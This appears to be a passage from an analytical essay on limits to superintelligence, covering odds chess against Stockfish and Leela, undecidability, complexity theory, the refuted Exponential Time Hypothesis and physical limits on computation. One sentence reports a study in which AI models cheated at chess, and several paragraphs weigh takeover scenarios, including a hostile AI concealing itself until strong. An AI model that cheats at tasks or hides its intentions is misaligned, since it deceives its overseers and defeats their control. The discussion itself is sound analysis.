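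Efficiency is separate from both superhuman ability and best possible ability. KataGo was superhuman but not efficient relative to Pelrine, who knew in advance what mistake it would make. An efficient agent can also fall well short of perfection. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a machine that looks into the future and always picks the action with the best result. People looking for errors could not tell an efficient agent's choices from the time machine's. But only the time machine could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key at once. According to the page, the metaphor is a poor guide to how much an efficient agent could do.

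In 2016, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky used the match to illustrate efficiency. He laughed at professionals who thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Lee then won the fourth game. In a note added to the published version, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, he conceded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that the range in which people can exploit a partly superhuman program might be wider than he had thought. The later attacks on KataGo support that concession.

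He still held that chess programs had been free of such flaws for years, so anyone who claimed to spot one unaided deserved the same laugh. The Arbital page on efficiency is more cautious and says that an odd-looking move by a chess program is not necessarily clever. The fortress positions show that the page is right. An amateur should still trust Stockfish's move over their own in nearly every position.

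One reader of that page offered a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew of, and it would be better than people at predicting its own errors, so people could never predict an error that it had missed. The proof depends on the machine being better than people at every task, including finding its own weak points. KataGo is superhuman at Go but is not better than people at finding its own weak points. Another reader pointed out that few arguments about AI require a machine that is smarter in every way. Yudkowsky agreed that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do.

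### The world around the board

People cannot find a better move than the one an efficient machine makes, and they cannot think of all the moves a cognitively uncontainable machine might make. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also describes a strong form, in which the machine relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it beforehand. For example, someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner. Even a program less smart than people can surprise them by searching where they don't look.

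Tic-tac-toe is an exception, because people can work through every possibility. Yudkowsky replies that this is true only of the game on paper. His *Logical game* distinguishes logical chess, in which the universe contains only the board and two players, from chess in the real world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further ways to win a real game, such as bribing or drugging the opponent, moving pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras. A superintelligence might use such means to win even a real game of tic-tac-toe.

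Several AI models have already cheated when they had to play the chess engine Stockfish, according to a study reported in *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025).

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, there are too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for people to find all the best ones. Second, people can't easily use what they know of the rules to prove that some result is out of reach. The real world meets both conditions, unlike logical tic-tac-toe, which meets neither.

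A proof about a game covers only the moves that the game allows. For example, a person who relies on the drawing strategy in tic-tac-toe assumes that the opponent can only fill in squares. Anyone who wants to put a firm limit on what a machine can achieve must therefore consider everything the machine can affect, which is hard to list completely.

The machine would win the larger contest only if the extra options include good ones that it can find and use. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* acknowledges that this condition can fail, and gives the example of a single peak on a flat plain, where nothing indicates which way to go. A combination lock on a safe is similar, because a wrong number gives no hint about the right one. With a million combinations and three tries, any mind has three chances in a million, unless there is another way into the safe. Yudkowsky would say there usually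 is, which is plausible for many safes but has to be shown for each one.

The extra options also have to help the machine more than its opponent. A human who is losing at chess can bribe the referee too, or switch the computer off. The theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory makes this point about the supposed battle between humans and AIs, in which people would use all the tools available to them. Hoel goes further in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, claiming that as strategy games become more complex, intelligence often matters less, because small disturbances grow, predictions get worse, and numbers and resources count for more.

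Neither Hoel nor Yudkowsky offers measurements to show that his claim is true in general, and each has examples in his favour. Persuading a guard leaves much more room for intelligence to help than tic-tac-toe does, while a battle that depends on next month's weather may leave less room than chess. A machine that drugs its opponent has won a different contest from the one on the board, and whether it could expect to win that contest depends on the same four premises.

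## Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player facing a much weaker one may start without a queen, a rook or some other piece, which is called giving odds. Odds games show how far skill can make up for a worse starting position.

### Two predictions

In his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel imagines a superintelligence a hundred times smarter than people at everything. He accepts that no person could do better than a draw against it in an even game of chess. But he argues that if it had only its king and pawns, even a casual player could trade off its pawns one by one and win.

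Hoel makes a similar prediction about StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently, because a fast thinker still has to play at the speed of the game. Last, he imagines a contest called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent has to subdue every nation without dying. He thinks no strategy can win it consistently, however intelligent the agent, because humanity vastly outnumbers the agent and starts with nearly all the resources.

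The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* rates AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at about 3500 and counts each pawn of material as about 200 rating points. On that basis, AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. By the Elo formula, the grandmaster would lose only about one point in 317 games.

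Hoel's prediction about king and pawns is hard to dispute. His StarCraft prediction has less support, since he cites no games. One of titotal's readers points out that in many strategy games the computer gets large extra resources at the hardest settings, and good human players still reliably beat it. Those players start far behind but are more skilful than the computer.

### An amateur against Stockfish

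titotal, whose rating of about 1100 gives him almost no chance in an even game, tested the question on himself. He removed pieces from Stockfish 14's side, set the program to the highest level on the chess site Lichess, and played until he had a rough idea of his chances.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | titotal's lead in material | His results | Rating he would need to do as well in an even game, by his estimate |
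|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | One win in about 50 games (2%) | 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Two wins in the four games he describes (50%) | 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | Nine wins in ten games (90%) | 3900 |

The samples are small, and the figure for rook odds depends on a single win, but the pattern is clear. An ordinary amateur with an extra queen beat a program far stronger than the world champion.

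He tried to avoid large blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop or knight three, he started with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had traded all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, so his lead had grown from 30% to 50%. The trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

Rook odds were much harder than the count suggests. The extra rook sits in a corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal in effect played the opening on equal terms. By the time the rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess programs for many years, gives piece values for the starting position in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that fit this experience. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop is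 worth 1, a knight is worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8, so two bishops are worth 7, compared with 4 for a rook.

A handicap also matters more between strong players. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A beginner soon loses the extra knight by mistake. As a child, titotal often lost to his father, a strong club player, even when his father played without a queen. The forum post's fixed value of 200 points per pawn doesn't account for this effect.

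### Programs that specialise in odds

Stockfish's developers did not design it for games that start a queen down, and titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better by choosing traps that suited the opponent. Volunteers have since built programs that do this by training versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's methods, for particular handicaps. In the training games, Leela always plays without a piece against a second neural network that imitates human play, so it learns both how to play with the handicap and what mistakes people are likely to make. Each training run uses 100,000 to 500,000 games.

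The results improved quickly. Time limits below give the minutes for the whole game plus the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Human player | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Human's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara, grandmaster | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 6 wins, 2 losses, 2 draws |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 1 win, 6 losses, 7 draws |
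| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Knight | 60+30 | 2 wins, 1 loss, 5 draws |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Knight | 3+2 | 8 losses, 1 draw |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Match drawn |
| By mid-2025 | Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Lost 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 2 wins, 7 losses, 5 draws |
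| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 5 wins, 18 losses, 8 draws |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | Won 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change between their matches to the specialised network, because Navara had played an ordinary Leela network, adjusted only to make it less likely to settle for a draw.

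Nakamura is among the best fast players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) writes that he expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more difference than it did. Leela's hardware got faster between Nakamura's knight-odds and rook-odds matches, but Kaufman thought this had only a modest effect.

The Jerusalem event is the best evidence from slow games. The players sat together in a chess club and competed for prize money, which encouraged serious play and made cheating difficult. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives their average rating as 2166. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 while playing up to a dozen games at once, at blitz speed, on a home computer. A player rated about 2321 would be expected to get the same score in even games. Many opponents were in their teens or early twenties, so their official ratings may have lagged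 behind their strength. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%.

In the March 2026 challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a game with no added time, Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong, the only winner, had a losing record on his first day. The next best score was 25–32. Kaufman then opened a challenge in which Leela plays without either knight, at three minutes a game, though one international master had already beaten it convincingly in slightly slower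 test games.

By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. Someone rated 1100 would have little chance at that speed. titotal's experiment measured how large a handicap Stockfish could overcome, but a program trained to play with missing pieces can overcome a much larger one.

The online results may somewhat overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts games from Lichess at fourteen handicaps, reports a suspected bias in Leela's favour, because its author wins more often than the charts predict. One user played more than a thousand of the games at a single handicap, which distorts one of the charts. But Leela is probably not close to the limit of how well a program could play at these handicaps. It exploits the mistakes of people in general, and the same post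 suggests that it could do better by studying each opponent's past games.

### Perfect replies and likely replies

Stockfish chooses its moves by assuming that the opponent will make the best possible replies. This works well in an even game, but in a lost position every move loses against perfect replies, so the assumption is little help in finding the move most likely to save the game.

The two ways of choosing a move *m* can be written as follows, where *r* is the opponent's reply, *v*(*m*, *r*) is the score the program can expect after both, and P(*r* | *m*) is the probability of that reply:

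- Against a perfect opponent: V(*m*) = the lowest value of *v*(*m*, *r*) over all replies *r*.
- Against a modelled opponent: V(*m*) = Σ P(*r* | *m*) · *v*(*m*, *r*), summed over all replies *r*.

Suppose a program that is a rook down can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it an expected 0.02 points whatever the reply. The other move sets a trap, in which one reply wins at once for the opponent and any other reply loses. The first rule gives the trap a value of 0, so the program plays the quiet move. If a human would miss the winning reply one time in five, the second rule gives the trap a value of 0.2, ten times that of the quiet move.

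Kaufman gives a real example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Leela could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Kaufman thought it was better to allow the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook would have been like resigning.

More computing can make an ordinary program worse at this. Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible positions, called nodes, and visits the promising ones more often. As the search continues, it finds the opponent's best reply to each trap, then gives up on the trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a change to prevent this:

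1. For Leela's own moves, the search works as usual.
2. For the opponent's moves, it also works as usual until it has visited the position a fixed number of times.
3. The program then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. From that point on it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, even if some of them turn out to be terrible.

For example, if a natural but losing reply received seven of the opponent's first ten visits, the search will keep choosing it 70% of the time. This lets Leela search deeper for its own moves without making the simulated opponent any less fallible.

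Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the ordinary search | Wins with the opponent's replies frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With 25 times as much computing, the ordinary search's win rate fell from 35% to 25%, while the new search's rose from 58% to 82%. The extra computing helped only when the program had a suitable model of its opponent. According to Joshi, the change added about 150 rating points against people online.

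Playing to an opponent's weaknesses is risky, as Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent every time, until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela similarly retreats pieces to avoid trades and chooses strange pawn structures, and an equally strong opponent could punish some of these moves. Kaufman argues, however, that avoiding even trades is right against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. The same reasoning supports titotal's strategy of trading pieces when ahead.

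Leela's model of its opponents also creates a weakness. The model treats them as strong enough to score 50%, so Leela often accepts an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. One forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted three blitz draws at rook odds, just after Nakamura lost his match at the same handicap. He used a simple method that leads to draws but not wins. He blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth, for more than a hundred moves in one game.

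### Why more time helps the human

The clock matters more in these games than in ordinary chess. Leela searches a fixed number of positions and usually moves within a second or two, so a longer time limit gives only the human more time to think. In the trap example, if the human has time to check and misses the refutation only once in a hundred games, the trap's value falls to 0.01, which makes it worse than the quiet move.

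Leela's performance at rook odds corresponds to a rating of about 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to people playing better in slow games than in blitz. He puts the usual gap at around 500 points, so the handicap seems to make extra time slightly more valuable. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different people.

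Between November 2024 and late January 2025, Leela played one-minute games without its queen against players rated above 3000 on Lichess, winning 338, drawing 50 and losing 58. Kaufman posted these totals in a discussion in which Blass also took part (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Kaufman added that even the best players needed either an extra second per move or two minutes on the clock instead of one to come out ahead.

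Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objects that such fast games prove little, because people make silly mistakes at that speed. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players rarely accept long matches for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He agrees that Leela's rating would fall by several hundred points in longer games. Whittington's objection is a good reason not to treat the blitz results as a measure of how well people can play. But it does not explain the results in Jerusalem, where the players had an hour and a half each and still lost most of the games.

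### Handicaps that are too large

According to Joshi, before 2023 even the top programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the programs started with missing pieces. People who judged from those programs greatly underestimated how large a disadvantage skill could overcome. The forum post's prediction about a grandmaster and a missing queen may still be right in slow games, and AlphaZero had not been trained to start that way. But the post's estimate that the program would play like someone rated 1500 is far too low for Leela, at least in fast games.

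Leela still cannot overcome some handicaps. For slow games, Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2600 would score 50% against it at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds. If Leela starts without either knight, he puts the figure nearer 2000 for established adults. Better programs will probably raise all these numbers, but they will still need their opponents to make mistakes, because a person who plays well enough with an extra queen wins whatever the program does.

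Very weak players can win if the handicap is large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in his life. Leela started without its bishops and knights, and he won on about his tenth attempt, after 40 minutes. He thought Leela's search was much less powerful when it had only a few pieces to move. Near the end, he could check each of its possible moves and make sure none of them hurt him.

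The rules set an absolute limit as well. A lone king can never checkmate, so a superintelligence left with only its king could draw at best, even against a beginner. In Hoel's example, the machine keeps its pawns, which could become queens if they reached the far side of the board. The machine could therefore win, but only after extraordinary blunders by its opponent.

### Odds chess and real conflict

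titotal warns that his experiment says very little about how large an advantage people would need in a real conflict with an AI. Chess has no secret information, new technology or allies who change sides, and he thinks all of these favour the more intelligent party. Human generals have won battles against much larger armies, so an advantage of 30% in numbers would not be the equivalent of a queen.

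Clancy suggests in a reply to the forum post about AlphaZero that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas. Go has more possible strategies. If programs discover more that people have missed in Go than in chess, superintelligence may be more powerful in contests that are even more open.

A chess handicap is also fixed and visible from the first move. One of titotal's readers argues that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might not know there was a contest until they had lost their advantage. Chess organisers also decide how long the human may think, but in a conflict a faster machine might be able to force the pace, and the blitz results show how much worse people do when rushed.

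Other differences favour people. The AI's real handicap could be much larger than a queen. In a scenario titotal imagines, the AI is discovered early, when it still depends on people for electricity and computers, and it faces all the world's armies together. People could also have help from other AIs. The prize challenges forbid such help, but a human a queen ahead would almost certainly beat Leela if Stockfish chose the human's moves. In a real conflict, titotal suggests, a less intelligent AI under human control might help to defeat a more intelligent one.

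Leela also had far more practice than an AI could get for a first conflict with humanity. Its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitate human players, and by December 2025 the odds programs had played a million games online. The board and the rules never changed, and losing a game did no harm. An AI could read a great deal about human behaviour, but its model of how whole societies make mistakes would have been tested much less.

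Hoel compares his lone conqueror to a StarCraft player who starts with a single worker unit on a map already covered with enemy bases. One of his readers notes that Alexander and Genghis Khan came close to conquering the world only because they started with large resources, which supports Hoel's point about starting positions. Another reader questions whether an AI would have to start from so little, since people might gradually choose to hand over their decisions to it.

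## Problems that no reasoner can solve

Some limits apply even to a superintelligence: logic rules out some methods altogether, complexity makes some searches far too long, and physics limits the speed and memory of any machine. A chess program can win without its queen only because people make mistakes, but there is no opponent to make mistakes when the obstacle is a theorem or a law of physics. Still, each of these limits rules out less than it first seems to.

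### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. It would be useful to have a tool that could read any program and report which kind it was. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can build one. The proof assumes that the tool exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether *p* halts on *x*.
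2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program *p*, D runs H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops. If H reports that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

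The proof does not depend on how H works or how fast it is. An AI that runs on a computer is itself a program, so no AI can be H. Walsh points out that better performance never makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy agrees, but suggests that new kinds of machine, such as quantum computers, would escape most other computational limits. Quantum computers would not escape this one, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though very slowly, and both can therefore decide exactly the same questions.

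The theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether every program halts, but the question is often easy for particular programs. For example, a program that prints one word and ends clearly halts. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for all Turing machines, a type of very simple computer, that have five states and two symbols and start on a blank tape. The ones that halt all do so within 47,176,870 steps.

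Other cases of the halting problem are as hard as open questions in mathematics. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture since it was proposed in 1742. A superintelligence might well settle it, and Turing's theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

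### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel had already found a limit on proof in 1931. By the modern form of his incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers neither provable nor disprovable. By his second theorem, such axioms also cannot prove their own consistency.

A version of the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose that some axioms prove only true statements and that, for every program, they prove either that it halts or that it doesn't. A computer could then find out whether any given program halts by working through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the question. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So some program runs for ever although the axioms cannot prove that it does.

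A statement that one set of axioms neither proves nor disproves may follow from a stronger set, but the stronger set will leave other statements undecided. Mathematicians have added axioms before, and a superintelligence could do the same, but like them it would have to judge whether the new axioms were true without a proof from the old ones. Most questions that scientists and engineers ask have no known connection with incompleteness.

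These theorems refute the claim that a superintelligent AI could solve any problem, if we take "any problem" literally. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, avoids the halting problem only because no computer could run it. But Yampolskiy is right that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

### Problems that take too long

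Many problems have a reliable solution method that is too slow to use. Complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in about *n*^*k* steps, where *k* is a fixed number. One example is whether a road network connects two towns. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is much harder. The standard example is 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Checking a choice takes one pass through the list, but there are 2^*n* choices to try.

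An exascale supercomputer does about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The table compares the largest problem it could solve in a second with the largest that a machine a million times faster could solve in the same time.

| Steps the method takes | Largest *n* with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest *n* with 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| *n*³ | 1 million | 100 million |
| 2^*n*, such as every choice of values in 3-SAT | 59 | 79 |
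| *n*!, such as every order in which to visit *n* cities | 19 | 24 |

Walsh uses this kind of growth to argue against the singularity. Each doubling of computer speed lets exhaustive search handle only one more variable, so even if speed grows exponentially, the size of solvable problems grows only linearly. For a method that takes *n*! steps, it grows even more slowly. He therefore expects complexity to limit AI's performance on many problems.

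Nobody knows whether NP problems require such long searches. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but this remains unproven, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer either way. Some other problems, such as finding the best move in chess on an *n* × *n* board without the fifty-move rule, provably need exponential time, so a superintelligence would need it too, whether or not P equals NP.

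### Why hard problems still get solved

The writer Ramez Naam uses complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to *N*², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

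In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself. He also rejects Naam's assumption that it would have a fixed amount of computing power. He mainly disputes a broader argument, and thinks every step of it is doubtful or false. The argument is that most important tasks are at least as hard as anything in NP, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. It concludes that the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and gains only slightly from doing so.

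Step counts in complexity theory usually describe the worst case, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. One planning program solved a satellite scheduling problem by turning it into a list of conditions like those in 3-SAT. The list had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions, and the search took 14.5 seconds. Exhaustive search would have been infeasible. Researchers have also found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities.

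A nearly optimal answer is often good enough. By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

Complexity limits an AI's rivals too. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than people have. Go on a board of any size is probably harder than the problems in NP, yet programs play it far better than people do. Small advantages can also matter. Freight companies have thin profit margins, so one that plans its routes 1% better than its competitors gains a lot.

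Walsh had anticipated part of this reply. He acknowledged that AI often copes with problems that are intractable in the worst case, but added that approximation has limits too. In 3-SAT, for example, each condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of values of its three variables, so choosing values at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more in the worst case, even when all the conditions can be met.

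In practice, the limit matters most for encryption. Its designers choose problems that are hard in the typical case, and an approximate solution is useless because a key with one wrong digit doesn't work. But a superintelligence that could not find a key by searching might still read the message by other means. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency got at encrypted data using methods including planting hardware in computers on their way to customers, weakening standards and stealing keys.

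Branwen concludes that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and that a tighter limit requires detailed analysis of particular tasks. Complexity is still useful evidence about a particular task. If the known methods take exponential time and the cases that matter are not unusually easy, a faster computer will not help much.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

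Even if P ≠ NP, some methods could solve 3-SAT in far fewer than 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on their speed, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant ε > 0, no method solves every 3-SAT problem in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems are hard.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that their AI models had found. OpenAI's model reached its proof on 16 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, and announced it on 26 October. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

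2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The exponent is *n* multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so for every ε > 0 the exponent eventually falls below ε*n*. The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, which is no saving, and about 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

The refutations are probably correct, though not everyone treats them as settled. Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate" refutations. In November, Brunner and colleagues treated the hypothesis as false, while *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described the refutations as claims. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review of OpenAI's work, but they wrote that their involvement should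 not count as certification. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version checked in Lean proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that this bound still refutes the hypothesis. Such a check makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so they leave P ≠ NP open. They would also speed up some related problems, but not every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* finds no such gain for several network problems in which the chosen points must all be connected. Brunner and colleagues show that many older results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis is equivalent to assuming that no method solves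 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any *c* below 1, such as 0.99. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is reasonable.

Nobody can use the algorithms in practice. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and that improvements could lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin wrote this preprint with Anthropic's models, so the estimate is not entirely independent, but OpenAI and Anthropic also state that their algorithms are not meant for use. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result does not directly break existing encryption.

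AI found something that researchers had missed for 27 years, and many of them had built their work on the assumption that it did not exist. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis, but Paturi was surprised, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. A superintelligence might overturn any limit that depends on an unproven conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, but no reasoner can overturn the halting theorem, which has been proven.

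### The physical limits of computation

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits on computing, without giving their values.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light, *c* | How fast a signal can travel | 299,792 km per second, or about 30 cm per nanosecond |
| Landauer's principle, *kT* ln 2 | The least energy needed to erase one bit at temperature *T* | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
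| Bremermann's limit, *c*²/*h* | How fast a given mass can process information | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound, 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | How many bits fit in a sphere of radius *R* with energy *E* | 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for one kilogram in a sphere of one metre radius |

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2π.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a larger mind needs more time to send information across itself. A computer the size of the Earth would need at least 43 milliseconds to send a signal from one side to the other. Landauer's principle holds because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to leave the machine as heat. Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system with little energy cannot change quickly from one distinguishable state to another. Jacob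 Bekenstein derived his bound from the physics of black holes.

An extreme example shows how these limits combine with exponential search. Suppose that a computer with the mass of the Earth ran at Bremermann's limit for the whole age of the universe, and that it could test one possibility for each bit it processed:

1. The Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, so the computer could test 8.1 × 10⁷⁴ possibilities a second.
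2. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which makes about 3.5 × 10⁹², or 2^307, possibilities in all.
3. A 512-bit key has 2^512 possible values. The computer would have tried about one in 4 × 10⁶¹ of them.

The same computer could go through every value of a 256-bit key in less than two and a half minutes, but only if it erased almost nothing. If it erased one bit for each value, Landauer's principle would be a far stricter limit than Bremermann's. Converting the whole Earth into energy would supply enough for only about 2^214 erasures, even at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space. A reversible computer, which never erases anything, could in principle avoid using this energy.

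A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could search a 512-bit space in about 2^256 steps. Bremermann's limit alone would allow that many, but the steps have to run one after another, and finishing them within the age of the universe would require almost 3 × 10⁵⁹ steps a second. Splitting the search among many machines makes it faster only by a factor of the square root of their number.

All of this assumes a search without hints. If someone picks a number below 2^512 and answers "higher" or "lower" to each guess, anyone can find it in about 512 guesses by halving the range each time. A superintelligence would do better than a human mainly by finding structure of this kind, and physics does not limit how much of it exists.

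### How far the brain is from the limits

Ordinary thinking is very far from the physical limits. The table uses rough estimates for a human brain: a mass of 1.4 kg, a power use of 20 watts and a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some serious estimates of the brain's speed are at least a hundred times higher, and others are at least a hundred times lower.

| | Human brain | Physical limit | Ratio |
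|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | About 120 metres per second at most | 300 million metres per second | 2.5 million |
| Energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at body temperature | About 7 million |
| Processing speed | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for the same mass | About 10³⁵ |
| Memory | About 10¹⁵ bits | 2.5 × 10⁴² bits for the same mass and size | About 10²⁷ |

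One operation in the brain may be equivalent to many bits, so these ratios are only a rough guide. No known material could come close to Bremermann's limit, because all of its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy. Even so, the figures support Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh that physical limits may be too remote to affect an intelligence explosion. A machine could vastly exceed people in speed and memory and still be far below those limits.

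The largest of these ratios makes much less difference to a problem that no method can solve faster than exhaustive search. A machine 10³⁵ times faster than a brain could handle only about 117 more variables than the brain in the same time.

### DeepMind's table of limits

The table of limits by Genewein and colleagues has six rows. They acknowledge that it does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, and going through the rows one by one shows why.

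| Kind of limit | What Genewein and colleagues include | Bearing on a cure for ageing |
|---|---|---|
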